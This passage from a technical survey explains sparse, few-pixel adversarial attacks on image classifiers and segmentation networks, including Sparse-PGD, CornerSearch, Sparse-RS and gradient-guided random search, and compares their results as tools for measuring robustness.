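where p holds a proposed change for every colour value in the image, and m is a mask with a 1 for each pixel in the support and a 0 for every other pixel. The idea of separating values from positions comes from an earlier attack called SAIF. Sparse-PGD adds a third array, with a continuous score for every pixel, and updates the scores instead of the mask. One iteration works as follows:

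1. Compute the gradient of the network's loss at the attacked image.
2. Move the proposed changes in p by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, keeping all colours valid. The default amount is 0.25, so a value can cross its whole range in four iterations.
3. Raise a pixel's score if switching on its proposed change should increase the loss, and lower it if the opposite is true.
4. Set m to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores and to 0 for the rest.

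Suppose k = 1, pixel A has a score of 0.4 and is in the support, and pixel B has a score of 0.1. If each iteration adds 0.15 to B's score and leaves A's unchanged, B reaches 0.55 after three iterations and replaces A. In PGD0, the projection would have erased B's small gain after each iteration.

Sparse-PGD has two versions, which differ in the second step. With the projected gradient, only the colours of pixels in the support change. A pixel that joins later brings the random colour it received at the start. With the unprojected gradient, the attack updates the colours of all pixels, so a new pixel arrives with a colour that the gradients have already shaped. That colour is still a guess, because the attack computed those gradients without the pixel's change in the image. (The formula for the unprojected version also weights each gradient by the pixel's score after squeezing it between 0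 and 1. This has no effect on the step, which uses only the gradient's sign.)

Neither version is always better. With 20 pixels on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L-infinity perturbations, the projected version left 9.0% robust accuracy and the unprojected one 15.6%. On a network trained to resist L2 perturbations, they left 13.5% and 12.0%, respectively. Zhong and Liu therefore run both.

The mask can also get stuck, because it changes only when a score enters or leaves the top k. If the mask stays the same for three iterations and the network still gives the right label, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores but keeps the proposed colours.

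Zhong and Liu added the components one at a time to PGD0 without restarts, using 20 pixels and a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L1 perturbations:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD0 without restarts | 49.4% |
| with separate values and mask | 58.0% |
| with continuous scores as well | 33.9% |
| with redrawing as well | 18.1% |

Separating values from positions alone made the attack weaker. The improvement came from the continuous scores and from redrawing them. Redrawing is random search rather than gradient descent. Changing the number of iterations before a redraw made almost no difference.

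### Making the changes hard to see

None of these attacks limits how conspicuous a changed pixel is. The simplest remedy is a per-pixel bound, which lets each colour value change by at most ε. In PGD0, the attacker only needs to clip to the narrower range before computing the gains. In the example with pixels A and B, a bound of 0.1 lets both pixels change by the same amount. A's gain becomes 0.17 and B's 0.13, so the projection now keeps A.

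Croce and Hein object that one bound for the whole image ignores what surrounds a pixel. In a clear sky, people notice almost any change, so ε would have to be tiny everywhere. They propose a σ-map, which gives each colour value its own limit. (This σ has nothing to do with σ-zero.) The map comes from three steps:

1. Take the standard deviation of the value and its left and right neighbours.
2. Do the same with the neighbours above and below.
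3. Take the square root of the smaller result.

For example, suppose a value of 0.5 has neighbours of 0.3 and 0.7 to its left and right, and 0.45 and 0.55 above and below. The vertical deviation is the smaller one, about 0.04, and its square root, σ, is about 0.2. On colour images, the attack may multiply the value by any factor from 1 − κσ to 1 + κσ. With κ = 0.4, the setting for CIFAR-10, the value can move between about 0.46 and 0.54.

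Using the smaller deviation protects straight edges as well as flat areas. Along a vertical edge, a pixel differs from its left or right neighbour but not from those above and below, so its limit is zero. The attack must also use the same multiplier strength for all three channels of a pixel, which mostly makes the pixel lighter or darker rather than changing its colour. A channel with a value of 0 can't change.

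The attack needs many more pixels under this restriction. In the photograph where Croce and Hein's unrestricted attack changed 0.04% of the pixels, or about 20, the attack with the σ-map changed 2.7%, or about 1,350. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, PGD0 reduced robust accuracy to 7.0% with 10 pixels, while the version with the σ-map reduced it only to 27.6% with 100 pixels, nearly a tenth of the image. On MNIST, robust accuracy was 3.6% under the unrestricted attack with 15 pixels and 49.2% under the σ-map attack with 50.

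The σ-map doesn't guarantee that the changes will go unnoticed. The gradient version always uses its whole budget and sometimes lightens one pixel while darkening the next, which makes both easier to see. Reducing κ makes the changes less visible, but the attack then succeeds less often.

Heshmati and colleagues penalize the largest change in the image instead of setting a fixed bound on it. They ran the same attack with and without the penalty, so their results show how many more pixels the attack changes when the changes must be faint. The table gives the number of changed pixels in untargeted attacks, all of which succeeded. With the penalty, the largest change averaged about 5 to 8 out of 255. Grouped changes are confined to parts of the image.

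| Type of change | CIFAR-10, small network | ImageNet, ResNet-152 | ImageNet, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered, any strength | 6 | 98 | 211 |
| Scattered and faint | 48 | 739 | 459 |
| Grouped, any strength | 15 | 666 | 860 |
| Grouped and faint | 101 | 1,342 | 1,249 |

Keeping scattered changes faint required about eight times as many pixels on the first two networks, but only about twice as many on the transformer. The ratio also depends on the attack. On the transformer, PGD0 needed 170 pixels without a limit on how much each pixel could change and 1,368 with one, about eight times as many.

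SparseFool needed hardly any extra pixels when its changes were capped at 25 out of 255. The changes here are three to five times fainter. An attacker may therefore need few extra pixels if the changes can be moderately visible, but making them invisible multiplies the number of pixels needed several times.

### Changing pixels in groups

Group-sparse attacks count groups of neighbouring pixels instead of single pixels, because scattered pixels don't mark out a region that a person could recognise. In ATOS, the groups are overlapping square windows, 4 by 4 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 16 by 16 on ImageNet.

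The overlap between windows draws the changes together. On CIFAR-10 the windows start at every pixel, so a pixel away from the border lies in 16 of them, and changing it makes all 16 count. Changing the pixel next to it adds only 4 more windows, since the two pixels share the other 12, while changing a pixel on the far side of the image adds another 16. The attack can therefore find regions of any shape without the attacker having to define them in advance.

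When Heshmati and colleagues set no limit on the strength of the changes, GSE was the closest competitor to ATOS among earlier group-sparse attacks. They measured how spread out the changes were by counting the overlapping 8-by-8-pixel windows that contained at least one changed pixel. On ResNet-152, GSE changed 558 pixels in 1,392 windows and succeeded on 98.4% of images. ATOS changed more pixels, 666, but in only 998 windows, and succeeded on every image. For the transformer, the paper lists 860 as both ATOS's pixel count and its window count. This is probably a mistake, because a pixel away from the border lies in 64 such windows.

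For faint changes, ATOS was compared with an older attack, StrAttack. On ResNet-152, StrAttack changed 9,324 pixels, about seven times as many as ATOS, even though its changes were stronger.

Zhong and Liu adapt Sparse-PGD to groups differently, by having the attacker choose a shape in advance, such as a row, a square or a letter. The mask then marks where to place copies of the shape instead of which single pixels to change, and the attack optimises the colours inside each copy as before.

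They used this version to test the trade-off between size and strength on an ordinary network that classified 100 ImageNet classes with 83.0% accuracy. A circle of 208 pixels reduced robust accuracy to 47.2% when each colour value could change by up to 8/255, and to 9.0% when the limit was 64/255. A letter "A" of 1,747 pixels reduced it to 3.8% with a limit of only 8/255.

The grouped attack also exposed a weakness in the original one. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist scattered changes, robust accuracy was 84.6% when the projected version of Sparse-PGD could change any 20 pixels, but 46.9% when it could change two squares of 3 by 3 pixels. Two squares contain at most 18 pixels, so an attacker who can change any 20 could make all the same changes. Ordinary accuracy was 89.8% in both tests, which suggests that the network was the same. If so, its true robust accuracy against 20-pixel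 attacks is at most 46.9%, and the original attack missed a large share of the errors it could have caused.

The settings may explain part of the difference. For groups, Zhong and Liu used steps one-twentieth as large and redrew the scores only after 50 unchanged iterations. The network's gradients are probably misleading too, because a black-box search with the same 20 pixels left 61.8%, far less than the gradient attack did.

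## Attacks by local and random search without gradients

A black-box attacker learns about the network only through queries, which are the main resource the attack uses. Differential evolution uses its queries to test a population of candidate pixels. Other black-box attacks make fuller use of the information from earlier queries about individual pixels, or keep one altered image and improve it step by step.

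### A local search around influential pixels

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, first measured how often changing one random pixel can cause an error. Their networks take normalised images, whose colour values range from a negative minimum to a positive maximum. The test keeps the sign of each of the pixel's colour channels and sets its magnitude to p. On CIFAR-10 with p = 100, almost 80% of the random pixels turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. But a value of 100 is far outside the valid range, so the result measures how sensitive the network is to a single pixel, not how often a permitted attack succeeds.

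They then used such single-pixel tests to guide a search that keeps the image valid:

1. Pick 10% of the pixels at random as candidates.
2. Apply the strong test to each candidate separately, and read the probability of the correct class.
3. Take the five candidates that lower this probability most, and change them in the image by a smaller, valid amount.
4. Stop if the label is wrong. Otherwise make every pixel within five rows and columns of those five a candidate, and return to step 2.

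The valid change multiplies each colour value by 1.5 and wraps it around if it leaves the range. If the range runs from −1 to 1, a value of 0.4 becomes 0.6, while 0.8 becomes 1.2 and wraps around to −0.8. Bright values can therefore turn dark in one step. The attack leaves a changed pixel alone for the next 30 rounds and gives up after 150 rounds, or 750 pixels. (The printed algorithm sorts the candidates the wrong way round and would select those that lower the probability least. The accompanying text makes the intended order clear.)

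On a Network in Network classifier for CIFAR-10, the attack raised the error rate from 11.65% to 97.63%. Successful attacks changed 3.75% of the pixels on average, or about 38. Changing that many at five pixels per round takes about eight rounds and at most about 4,200 queries.

ImageNet was harder to attack. The attack succeeded on about 85% of the images that a small VGG network classified correctly, but on only 48% for the more accurate VGG-19. It changed roughly 220 pixels per image on the first network and 280 on the second. More than 23% of the pixels it chose were among the 10% with the largest gradients, so the search found some of the pixels that a white-box attacker would choose.

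Like JSMA, this attack never restores a pixel it has changed. Its early rounds also depend on a random tenth of the image, so it can make many changes in a mediocre neighbourhood before it reaches a better one.

### Restoring pixels after an error

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, reversed the direction of the search. Their Pointwise attack first causes an error with far too many changes and then undoes as many as possible:

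1. Turn random pixels black or white, and add more of this noise until the network gives a wrong label.
2. Restore one changed pixel. If the label is still wrong, leave it restored. Otherwise put the change back.
3. Go through the changed pixels in this way until none can be restored.

The attack needs only the predicted label. It starts from a misclassified image, so the attacker learns from every query whether a changed pixel is still needed for the error. An attacker starting from the original image would learn nothing until the label changed.

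Working backwards also succeeds on the four-pixel example where the greedy attacks failed, in which A and B lower the margin only when both are white. If the noise has turned all four pixels white, the margin is −1.2. Restoring C and D raises it to −0.5, and the image is still misclassified. Restoring A or B would bring back the correct label, so the attack leaves both white, whatever order it tries the pixels in.

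The order can matter in other cases. Suppose the margin is 1, one pixel lowers it by 1.2 and three others lower it by 0.4 each. With all four changed, the margin is −1.4. If the attack tries the strong pixel first, it restores that pixel, because the other three still keep the margin at −0.2. It then needs all three, although changing the strong pixel alone would have been enough. Restarting with new noise and a new order may avoid this mistake, and Schott and colleagues ran the attack with ten restarts.

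On an ordinary MNIST network, random noise alone had to change a median of 44 pixels, and the full attack had to change 9. On a network trained against L-infinity attacks, the full attack had to change only 4. Schott and colleagues' own classifier, ABS, fits a separate generative model of each digit to the image and chooses the digit with the best fit. The median was 22 pixels for ABS and 36.5 for a version that first rounds every pixel to black or white.

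### CornerSearch

Croce and Hein designed CornerSearch to avoid dependence on earlier picks. It tests every pixel once, then samples combinations of the most promising changes.

The first phase tries the eight corner values at every pixel, which takes 8,192 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 on an ImageNet image. Greyscale images have only two corner values, black and white, so an MNIST image takes 2 × 784 = 1,568 queries. If any change causes an error, the attack stops with a one-pixel solution.

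Otherwise it ranks the changes once for each wrong class, by the score of that class minus the score of the correct class. It also makes one more list, using the wrong class that scores highest for each change. This gives ten lists for CIFAR-10, where each image has nine wrong classes.

In the second phase, the attack draws k changes from the top N of a list, applies them together and submits the result. It draws the change in place i with probability

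P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1) / N².

With N = 100, the setting for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the first change has a probability of 1.99% and the last 0.01%. Drawing two places at random and keeping the better one is equivalent. About half the draws come from the top 29 places, so the attack favours strong changes but still tries weaker ones.

The attack starts with k = 2 and makes 1,000 combinations from each list before raising k by one. On CIFAR-10, this takes 10,000 queries for each value of k, and up to 490,000 in total if the attack reaches its limit of 50 pixels. Because no combination depends on the result of another, the network can process them in large batches, which is faster than running the same queries one at a time.

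The second phase can find pairs of changes that only work together, if both are on the list. In the four-pixel example, turning C white ranks first and D second, followed by A and B, which have no effect alone. With N = 4, each draw of two changes has a 2.3% chance (2 × 3/16 × 1/16) of selecting A and B, so 1,000 draws would almost certainly include the pair. In a real image, the list holds only 100 of thousands of possible changes, so it would seldom include a pixel that has no effect alone.

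### How few pixels each attack needs

Croce and Hein compared CornerSearch with five other attacks on Network in Network classifiers, using the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. The success rates cover correctly classified images, and the other figures are numbers of changed pixels.

| Attack | Access | MNIST success | MNIST median | MNIST mean | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 mean |
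|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CornerSearch | black-box | 97.38% | 7 | 9.21 | 99.56% | 2 | 2.75 |
| Pointwise, 10 restarts | black-box | 92.35% | 8 | 8.82 | 100% | 3 | 4.63 |
| Local search of 2016 | black-box | 91.39% | not given | 17.56 | 97.32% | not given | 38.4 |
| SparseFool | white-box | 100% | 12 | 19.44 | 100% | 12 | 16.10 |
| Carlini and Wagner | white-box | 87.9% | 44 | 46.04 | 100% | 11 | 16.55 |
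| JSMA | white-box | 99.6% | 46 | 83.92 | 100% | 47 | 54.5 |

The two best attacks in the table don't use gradients. Pointwise uses only the predicted labels, yet the median number of pixels it changed on CIFAR-10 was a quarter of SparseFool's. The white-box attacks used more information, but they either solved a different problem first, such as an L2 or L1 attack, or kept the pixels they chose early on.

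The comparison is not entirely equal. Croce and Hein copied the local search results from the 2016 paper, which used different trained networks. CornerSearch's limit of 50 pixels also lowers its means slightly, because images that need more pixels count as failures and are left out. On MNIST, Pointwise has the lower mean of the two but fails on more images, which are probably hard ones.

For larger images, Croce and Hein used a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes and attacked the 89 of 100 images that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. CornerSearch succeeded on 93.26% of them, changing a median of 50 pixels, while SparseFool succeeded on all of them with a median of 101. SparseFool was about 55 times as fast.

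CornerSearch can also use the σ-map, which limits changes to places where people are unlikely to notice them. Each pixel then has only two options, lighter or darker. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, when allowed to change up to 100 pixels, this version left 52.4% robust accuracy, compared with 27.6% for the gradient version. But it usually changed only a few pixels, so its changes were harder to see.

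### Sparse-RS

A first phase of 401,408 queries is too expensive for most attackers. Croce and colleagues dropped it in Sparse-RS, which learns about pixels only through whole supports. The attack works within a fixed budget of k pixels:

1. Choose k pixels at random and give each a random corner value.
2. Restore some of them and replace them with the same number of random new pixels, again at random corner values.
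3. Submit the new image. Keep the swap if the loss falls. Otherwise go back to the previous image.
4. Return to step 2 until the network makes an error or the queries run out.

The attack minimises the margin when untargeted and the cross-entropy of the target class when targeted. It keeps k pixels changed at every step and sets each to an extreme colour, on the assumption that larger changes cause an error sooner. A pixel keeps its colour while it stays in the set of changed pixels, so the attack can correct a bad colour only by dropping the pixel and drawing it again later.

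The number of swapped pixels shrinks over the run. With k = 150 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the swap size in the ImageNet settings is about 22 pixels at first, 11 after 50 queries, 6 after 1,000 and 2 after 8,000. Large swaps improve a poor support quickly, but once most of its pixels are useful, a large swap is likely to remove some of them.

Large swaps can also escape local minima that single swaps can't. In the four-pixel example with k = 2, suppose the attack begins with C and D, which give a margin of 0.3. Replacing either one with A or B raises the margin to 0.6 or 0.7, so the attack rejects all one-pixel swaps. Replacing both at once lowers the margin to −0.5.

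### Why random swaps can be efficient

Croce and colleagues calculate the expected number of queries for a linear classifier with d inputs that are each either on or off. Suppose the attack swaps one input at a time and needs all k of its inputs to come from the m most useful ones. If i of them already do, a random swap replaces a poor input with a useful one with probability

(k − i)/k × (m − i)/(d − k).

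The first factor is the chance of removing a poor input, and the second is the chance of drawing a useful one. The average wait for such a swap is one divided by this probability. Adding the waits from i = 0 to k − 1 gives

expected queries = k(d − k) × the sum of 1 / ((k − i)(m − i)).

For an ImageNet image with d = 50,176 pixels and k = 50, the expected number of queries is about 2,270 if any of the best 5,000 pixels will do, and about 24,500 if only the best 500 will. Measuring every pixel separately would take 50,176. Random swaps therefore need far more queries when the attack requires a nearly perfect support than when many different supports would work.

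A neural network isn't linear, so the formula describes it at best approximately and close to the original image.

### Results on ImageNet

Croce and colleagues attacked two ordinary ImageNet networks, testing each on the images it classified correctly from a set of 500. They allowed 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones.

| Network | Goal | Pixels | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
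|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | any error | 50 | 97.6% | 737 | 88 |
| ResNet-50 | any error | 50 | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 |
| VGG-16 | any error | 150 | 100% | 171 | 25 |
| ResNet-50 | any error | 150 | 100% | 359 | 49 |
| VGG-16 | random target | 150 | 98.2% | 9,895 | 4,914 |
| ResNet-50 | random target | 150 | 95.6% | 14,470 | 6,960 |

The means include failed attacks, which use up the whole query limit. On ResNet-50 with 50 pixels, the 5.4% of attacks that failed account for 540 of the mean 1,176 queries, and successful attacks took about 670 on average. The medians are much lower. With 150 pixels, the attack fooled VGG-16 on half the images within 25 queries, enough for only a few rounds of swaps. Almost any scattering of 150 extreme colours must have brought those images close to misclassification.

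A black-box attacker could instead estimate gradients by comparing the loss at two images a small step apart along a random direction, which takes two queries per direction. Croce and colleagues used such estimates in PGD0, the projected gradient attack. With 50 pixels and the same limit, it succeeded on 49.1% of the VGG-16 images and 38.0% of the ResNet-50 images. An ImageNet image has 150,528 colour values, so comparing losses along one random direction gives very little information about any of them.

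Sparse-RS also beat attacks that had access to the true gradients. With 50 pixels, it reached error rates of 98.2% and 95.8% over all 500 images, including those the networks already misclassified, while white-box PGD0 reached 87.0% and 81.2%. CornerSearch reached 82.0% and 72.0% on a sample of 100 images, although it used 600,000 queries per image.

Gradient-based attacks sometimes outperform Sparse-RS. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50 limited to 150 colour values, Sparse-RS succeeded on 80.0% of images and the white-box attack PDPGD on 94.2%. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that, with a limit of 50 pixels on the ImageNet transformer XCiT, Sparse-RS left 40.3% of images unbroken and Sparse-PGD left 30.5%.

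One reason is that Sparse-RS guesses both the position and the colour of a new pixel. The same preprint tested a search that chose positions at random but set each colour by the sign of the gradient. On nine CIFAR-10 networks, this search accepted 1.3 to 3.0 times as many new pixels as one that chose random corners of the colour cube. On ImageNet networks, it accepted only 6% to 22% more.

Random search is especially useful on models whose gradients are impractical to compute. ABS runs an optimisation for every prediction, so Schott and colleagues had to use black-box attacks to judge its resistance to sparse changes. Croce and colleagues later tested ABS on 100 MNIST images with a budget of 12 pixels. They reported error rates of 31% under the Pointwise attack, 29% under CornerSearch and 55% under Sparse-RS. For the version of ABS that rounds pixels, the rates were 23%, 28% and 51%. Both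 models were considerably easier to fool than the first evaluation suggested.

### Searching for a patch

The same search works when the changed pixels must form a square. The square's position then determines which pixels change, and the attack alternates between moving the square and recoloring parts of it. For untargeted attacks, Croce and colleagues tried four recolorings for every move and made both kinds of change smaller over the run.

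With a limit of 10,000 queries, a patch of 20 by 20 pixels fooled VGG-16 on 87.8% of images and ResNet-50 on 79.5%. Attacks limited to 50 scattered pixels succeeded more often, although the patch has eight times as many pixels. Choosing each pixel's position freely evidently helped the attacker more than changing a larger number of pixels.

### Searching with the label alone

Sparse-RS needs the classifier's scores to decide whether a swap helped, so label-only attacks tend to start from an already misclassified image instead, as Pointwise does. SparseEvo (2022) also needs such a starting point, but it replaces Pointwise's one-by-one restoration of original values with an evolutionary search. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) describes SparseEvo as optimising a binary vector that marks the positions of the changed pixels.

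The vector has one entry per pixel, so the search no longer has to cover every possible colour. An evolutionary search can also alter several entries at once. When Pointwise restores the strong pixel and leaves three weak ones changed, no single restoration improves the result, but a candidate that changes the strong pixel again and restores the weak ones does. *RLGPA* reports that SparseEvo performs strongly against both convolutional networks and transformers. The paper's own attack also needs only the label, and uses reinforcement learning to guide its search.

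### Borrowed colours and learned searches

BruSLeAttack (2024) also separates positions from colours, but it uses scores. According to *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the attack takes replacement pixels from a synthetic image and selects them with a Bayesian search. Once that image is fixed, each position has only one possible new colour. When the attack changes 10 pixels, this removes a choice among 8^10 (about a billion) combinations of corner values. The Bayesian search uses scores from earlier queries to estimate which positions to try next, whereas Sparse-RS draws every new position with equal probability.

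The drawback is that a good position may come with a poor colour. Even so, *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which tests a defence, treats BruSLeAttack as the state of the art among score-based sparse attacks. It runs the attack with 10 and 30 pixels on CIFAR-10 and with 100 and 300 pixels on ImageNet.

Pixle repeatedly rearranges small groups of neighbouring pixels in the attacked image to lower the loss. It uses only colours already in the image, so it needs no corner values, though a moved pixel can still stand out in its new surroundings. The attack has fewer options on an image with little variety in colour.

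RFPAR (2024) trains a program, called an agent, to choose which pixels to change and what colours to give them. The agent receives a reward when a change harms the classifier's prediction, and REINFORCE, a standard learning rule, makes well-rewarded proposals more likely. The attack stores the best proposal so far. When the reward stops improving, it applies that proposal to the image, resets the agent and begins again from the altered image. The agent can learn which regions are vulnerable, but it needs queries to learn before its proposals become better than random ones.

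Song and colleagues compared some of these methods in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image. They adapted three attacks from image classification to use only the predicted labels and allowed each about 1,000 queries per image. The table gives results for Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. Overlap is the agreement between the predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

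| Attack | DeepLabv3: overlap | Pixels changed | Mean queries | SegFormer: overlap | Pixels changed | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.798 | 0 | 0 | 0.802 | 0 | 0 |
| Pointwise | 0.433 | 5.72% | 997 | 0.594 | 10.51% | 998 |
| SparseEvo | 0.228 | 5.43% | 989 | 0.602 | 5.30% | 994 |
| RFPAR, labels only | 0.176 | 4.51% | 965 | 0.566 | 4.51% | 959 |

With the same number of queries, SparseEvo did far more damage than Pointwise to DeepLabv3, a convolutional network, while changing about as many pixels. On SegFormer, a transformer, the two attacks did similar damage, but SparseEvo changed half as many pixels. Pointwise can restore at most one pixel per query, so 1,000 queries are too few to undo most of its initial noise on a large image. This limit would matter much less on a small CIFAR-10 image.

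RFPAR was the strongest of the three on both networks, although its lead over SparseEvo was modest. Song and colleagues found that RFPAR concentrated its queries on a few regions that were easy to attack. They therefore gave its agent a separate crop of the image for each class, and rewarded it only for the net increase in wrongly labelled pixels. On SegFormer, this lowered the overlap from 0.566 to 0.341 and reduced the share of pixels changed from 4.51% to 3.96%.

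## Measuring robustness to a fixed number of changed pixels

When an attack fails on an image, a better search may still find an error there. The MNIST classifier ABS, for example, looked much less robust once Croce and colleagues replaced the Pointwise attack with Sparse-RS. White-box attacks have the same problem, because the model's gradients can misdirect the search.

### Gradient masking on MNIST

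Gradient masking is a state in which gradients mislead the attacker, so that a model looks more robust than it is. A flat stretch in the margin is enough to cause it. Suppose the brightness x of a black pixel affects the margin as follows:

margin = 1 − 3 × max(0, x − 0.5).

At x = 0 the derivative is zero, which gives a gradient attack no basis for selecting this pixel. Turning the pixel white lowers the margin to −0.5 and causes an error. An attack that tries white finds this error in one query.

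Croce and Hein ran four attacks on two MNIST networks of the same design, one with ordinary training and one trained against L-infinity attacks. The table gives robust accuracy on 500 images when the attacker may change 15 pixels.

| Attack | Uses gradients | Ordinary network | L-infinity network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | yes | 41.2% | 96.0% |
| PGD0 | yes | 3.6% | 60.0% |
| Pointwise | no | 25.6% | 1.6% |
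| CornerSearch | no | 9.2% | 0.0% |

L-infinity training more than doubled the network's measured robustness to sparse changes under SparseFool, but reduced it from a low level to zero under CornerSearch. The lowest figure in each column is the most credible estimate, which gives 3.6% for the ordinary network and 0.0% for the L-infinity-trained one.

Croce and Hein don't call this gradient masking, and SparseFool's 96.0% may have a second cause. SparseFool minimises the L1 norm, so it can find an error but fail the test by changing more than 15 pixels. PGD0 is better evidence because it always stays within the pixel budget. It found no error on 60% of the images, while CornerSearch found one on all of them.

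Gradient-free attacks can also be weaker than gradient-based ones. PGD0, which is gradient-based, beat both gradient-free attacks on the ordinary network. On a third network, trained against L2 attacks, robust accuracy was 34.0% under PGD0 and 55.4% under CornerSearch. An evaluation therefore needs both kinds of attack.

### Sparse-AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a widely used set of four attacks for measuring robustness to dense perturbations. Zhong and Liu built a counterpart for sparse changes, sparse-AutoAttack, from three attacks with 10,000 iterations each:

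1. Sparse-PGD with the unprojected gradient, which updates the colours of all pixels.
2. Sparse-PGD with the projected gradient, which updates only the colours of pixels in the support.
3. Sparse-RS, the random search.

An image counts as broken if any of the three attacks causes an error, and the remaining attacks are then skipped. Zhong and Liu left out the momentum, adaptive step sizes and special loss function of the dense version because none of them helped with sparse changes.

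The table shows their results on four CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 20 pixels, as robust accuracy on the whole test set.

| Network trained against | Unprojected | Projected | Sparse-RS | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity attacks | 15.6% | 9.0% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| L2 attacks | 5.8% | 6.3% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| L1 attacks | 18.8% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| Sparse-PGD itself | 81.7% | 84.6% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

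Sparse-PGD is stronger on the L1 and L2 networks, where the gradients are useful for finding adversarial changes. Sparse-RS is stronger on the L-infinity network, and far stronger on the network trained against Sparse-PGD. The attacks also succeed on different images. On 500 images, with 600 changed pixels allowed, a traffic-sign network's accuracy was 88.4% under Sparse-RS and 88.6% under projected Sparse-PGD, but 85.4% under all three attacks together.

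Zhong and Liu attribute gradient masking under a pixel budget to the shape of the permitted set. The set isn't convex, so projecting an update back onto it often turns the update away from the gradient. This can't be the whole explanation, because later measurements show that the gradient itself points the wrong way on some networks.

Sparse-AutoAttack also misses some changes that cause errors. When it changed two squares of 3 by 3 pixels, at most 18 pixels in total, it reduced accuracy to 46.7% on what appears to be the network in the last row. As with Sparse-PGD alone, the 20-pixel attacks could have made all the same changes, so the 61.7% figure is probably at least 15 points too high.

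### Proposing changes and accepting them

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* examines whether a single attack could replace the three. It treats every attack with a pixel budget as a local search that keeps a current support (the set of changed pixels) and the colours of those pixels. At each iteration, a proposal rule generates a modified version, and an acceptance rule determines whether it replaces the current one. The preprint's own attack is Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS).

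| Attack | Proposal | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD | follows from the gradient | always |
| Sparse-RS | random pixels, random corner values | only if the loss falls |
| GRS | random pixels, weighted by the gradient, with colours set by its signs | only if the margin falls |

(CornerSearch fits this description less well, because none of its combinations depends on an earlier one.)

The acceptance rule matters most when the gradient is useless. The preprint shows how much it matters with a simplified example in which the image has 1,024 pixels, the attack can change up to 20 of them, and it needs to change any ten of the 50 helpful pixels to succeed.

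The first case is an attack that accepts every step and chooses its supports without information about which pixels help. For any ten pixels in the support, the probability that all ten are helpful is at most (50/1,024)^10, or about 7.7 × 10^−14. A support of 20 pixels contains 184,756 sets of ten, so the probability that at least one set is entirely helpful is at most 1.4 × 10^−8. The attack therefore succeeds, on average, at most once in about 7 × 10^7 steps.

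Now suppose the attack swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps a swap only if the margin falls. The formula for random swaps on a linear classifier gives an average wait of 20.1 steps for the first helpful pixel and 44.5 for the tenth, with a total of about 300 steps for all ten. The improvement comes from keeping partial progress, since the attack still chooses pixels at random. The total is also low because ten helpful pixels are enough. Filling the whole support with them would take about 2,070 steps by the same formula.

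The figure of 7 × 10^7 shows how badly an attack that accepts every change can fail when its gradients carry no information. It doesn't describe Sparse-PGD on most networks, where the gradients are informative. The figure of 300 is optimistic because it assumes that each helpful pixel lowers the margin on its own, which isn't true of A and B in the four-pixel example.

### When the gradient can be trusted

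A larger change allows a larger error in the gradient's estimate of the margin. If a grey pixel changes by v, the error is at most λv²/2, where λ again limits how quickly the slope of the margin can change.

Suppose the slope is −0.6 and λ = 2. A dense attack might brighten the pixel by 0.03. The predicted change in the margin is then −0.018, with an error of at most 0.0009, or 5% of the prediction. A sparse attack turns the pixel from black to white, so v = 1. The predicted change is −0.6, but the error can be as large as 1, so the true change could be anywhere from −1.6 to +0.4, and the margin might not fall at all. The margin is certain to fall only if the predicted fall is larger than λ/2, or 3λ/2 for a pixel with three colour channels.

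The preprint measures the quality of the predictions directly, instead of estimating λ, on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet networks. A trial search ran on each network and stopped just before step 100 or step 1,000. The test then changed each unchanged pixel in turn to the corner value indicated by the gradient, restored each changed pixel in turn, and compared the true changes in the margin with the predicted ones. The findings below are from just before step 1,000.

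The size of the predicted gain from a new pixel is a poor guide to the true gain in every case. On two networks that Zhong and Liu trained against Sparse-PGD, the correlation between predicted and true changes was negative, at −0.29 and −0.13. Even the ranking of pixels was partly reversed, so an attacker who always took the top-ranked pixel would tend to pick a bad one. Both the gradients and the projection are at fault on these networks.

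The gradient's predictions can be especially inaccurate for the highest-ranked pixels on ImageNet. On a robust ResNet-18, the gradient predicted that adding one of the top 0.1% of pixels would lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but the margin rose by 0.020. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity attacks, the top pixels lowered the margin by 0.072 instead of the predicted 0.461.

The gradient often predicted the effect of removing a changed pixel much better than the effect of adding a new one. On the four robust ImageNet networks, its ranking of the changed pixels had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with their true contributions, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for its ranking of new pixels. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for changed pixels was at least 0.36 on the five networks where Sparse-PGD beat Sparse-RS and at most 0.25 on the seven where it lost. Twelve networks are too few to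 establish a general rule, but an evaluator could use this correlation to check for misleading gradients before relying on a gradient attack.

The signs of the gradient also help choose a colour. They indicated the best of the eight corner values in 26% to 36% of cases on nine publicly available robust CIFAR-10 networks and in 15% to 23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% for guessing. On the two networks trained against Sparse-PGD, the signs did no better than guessing.

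### The steps of GRS

GRS uses the gradient for each choice only as far as these measurements support it:

1. Choose k random pixels and give them random valid colours. Compute the margin and the gradient.
2. For every unchanged pixel, compute the predicted fall in the margin if it moved to its best corner value. For every changed pixel, compute how much it currently lowers the margin according to the gradient.
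3. Draw some pixels to add and the same number to remove. Follow the ranking of new pixels loosely and the ranking of removals more closely.
4. Set the new pixels to the corner values given by the signs of the gradient.
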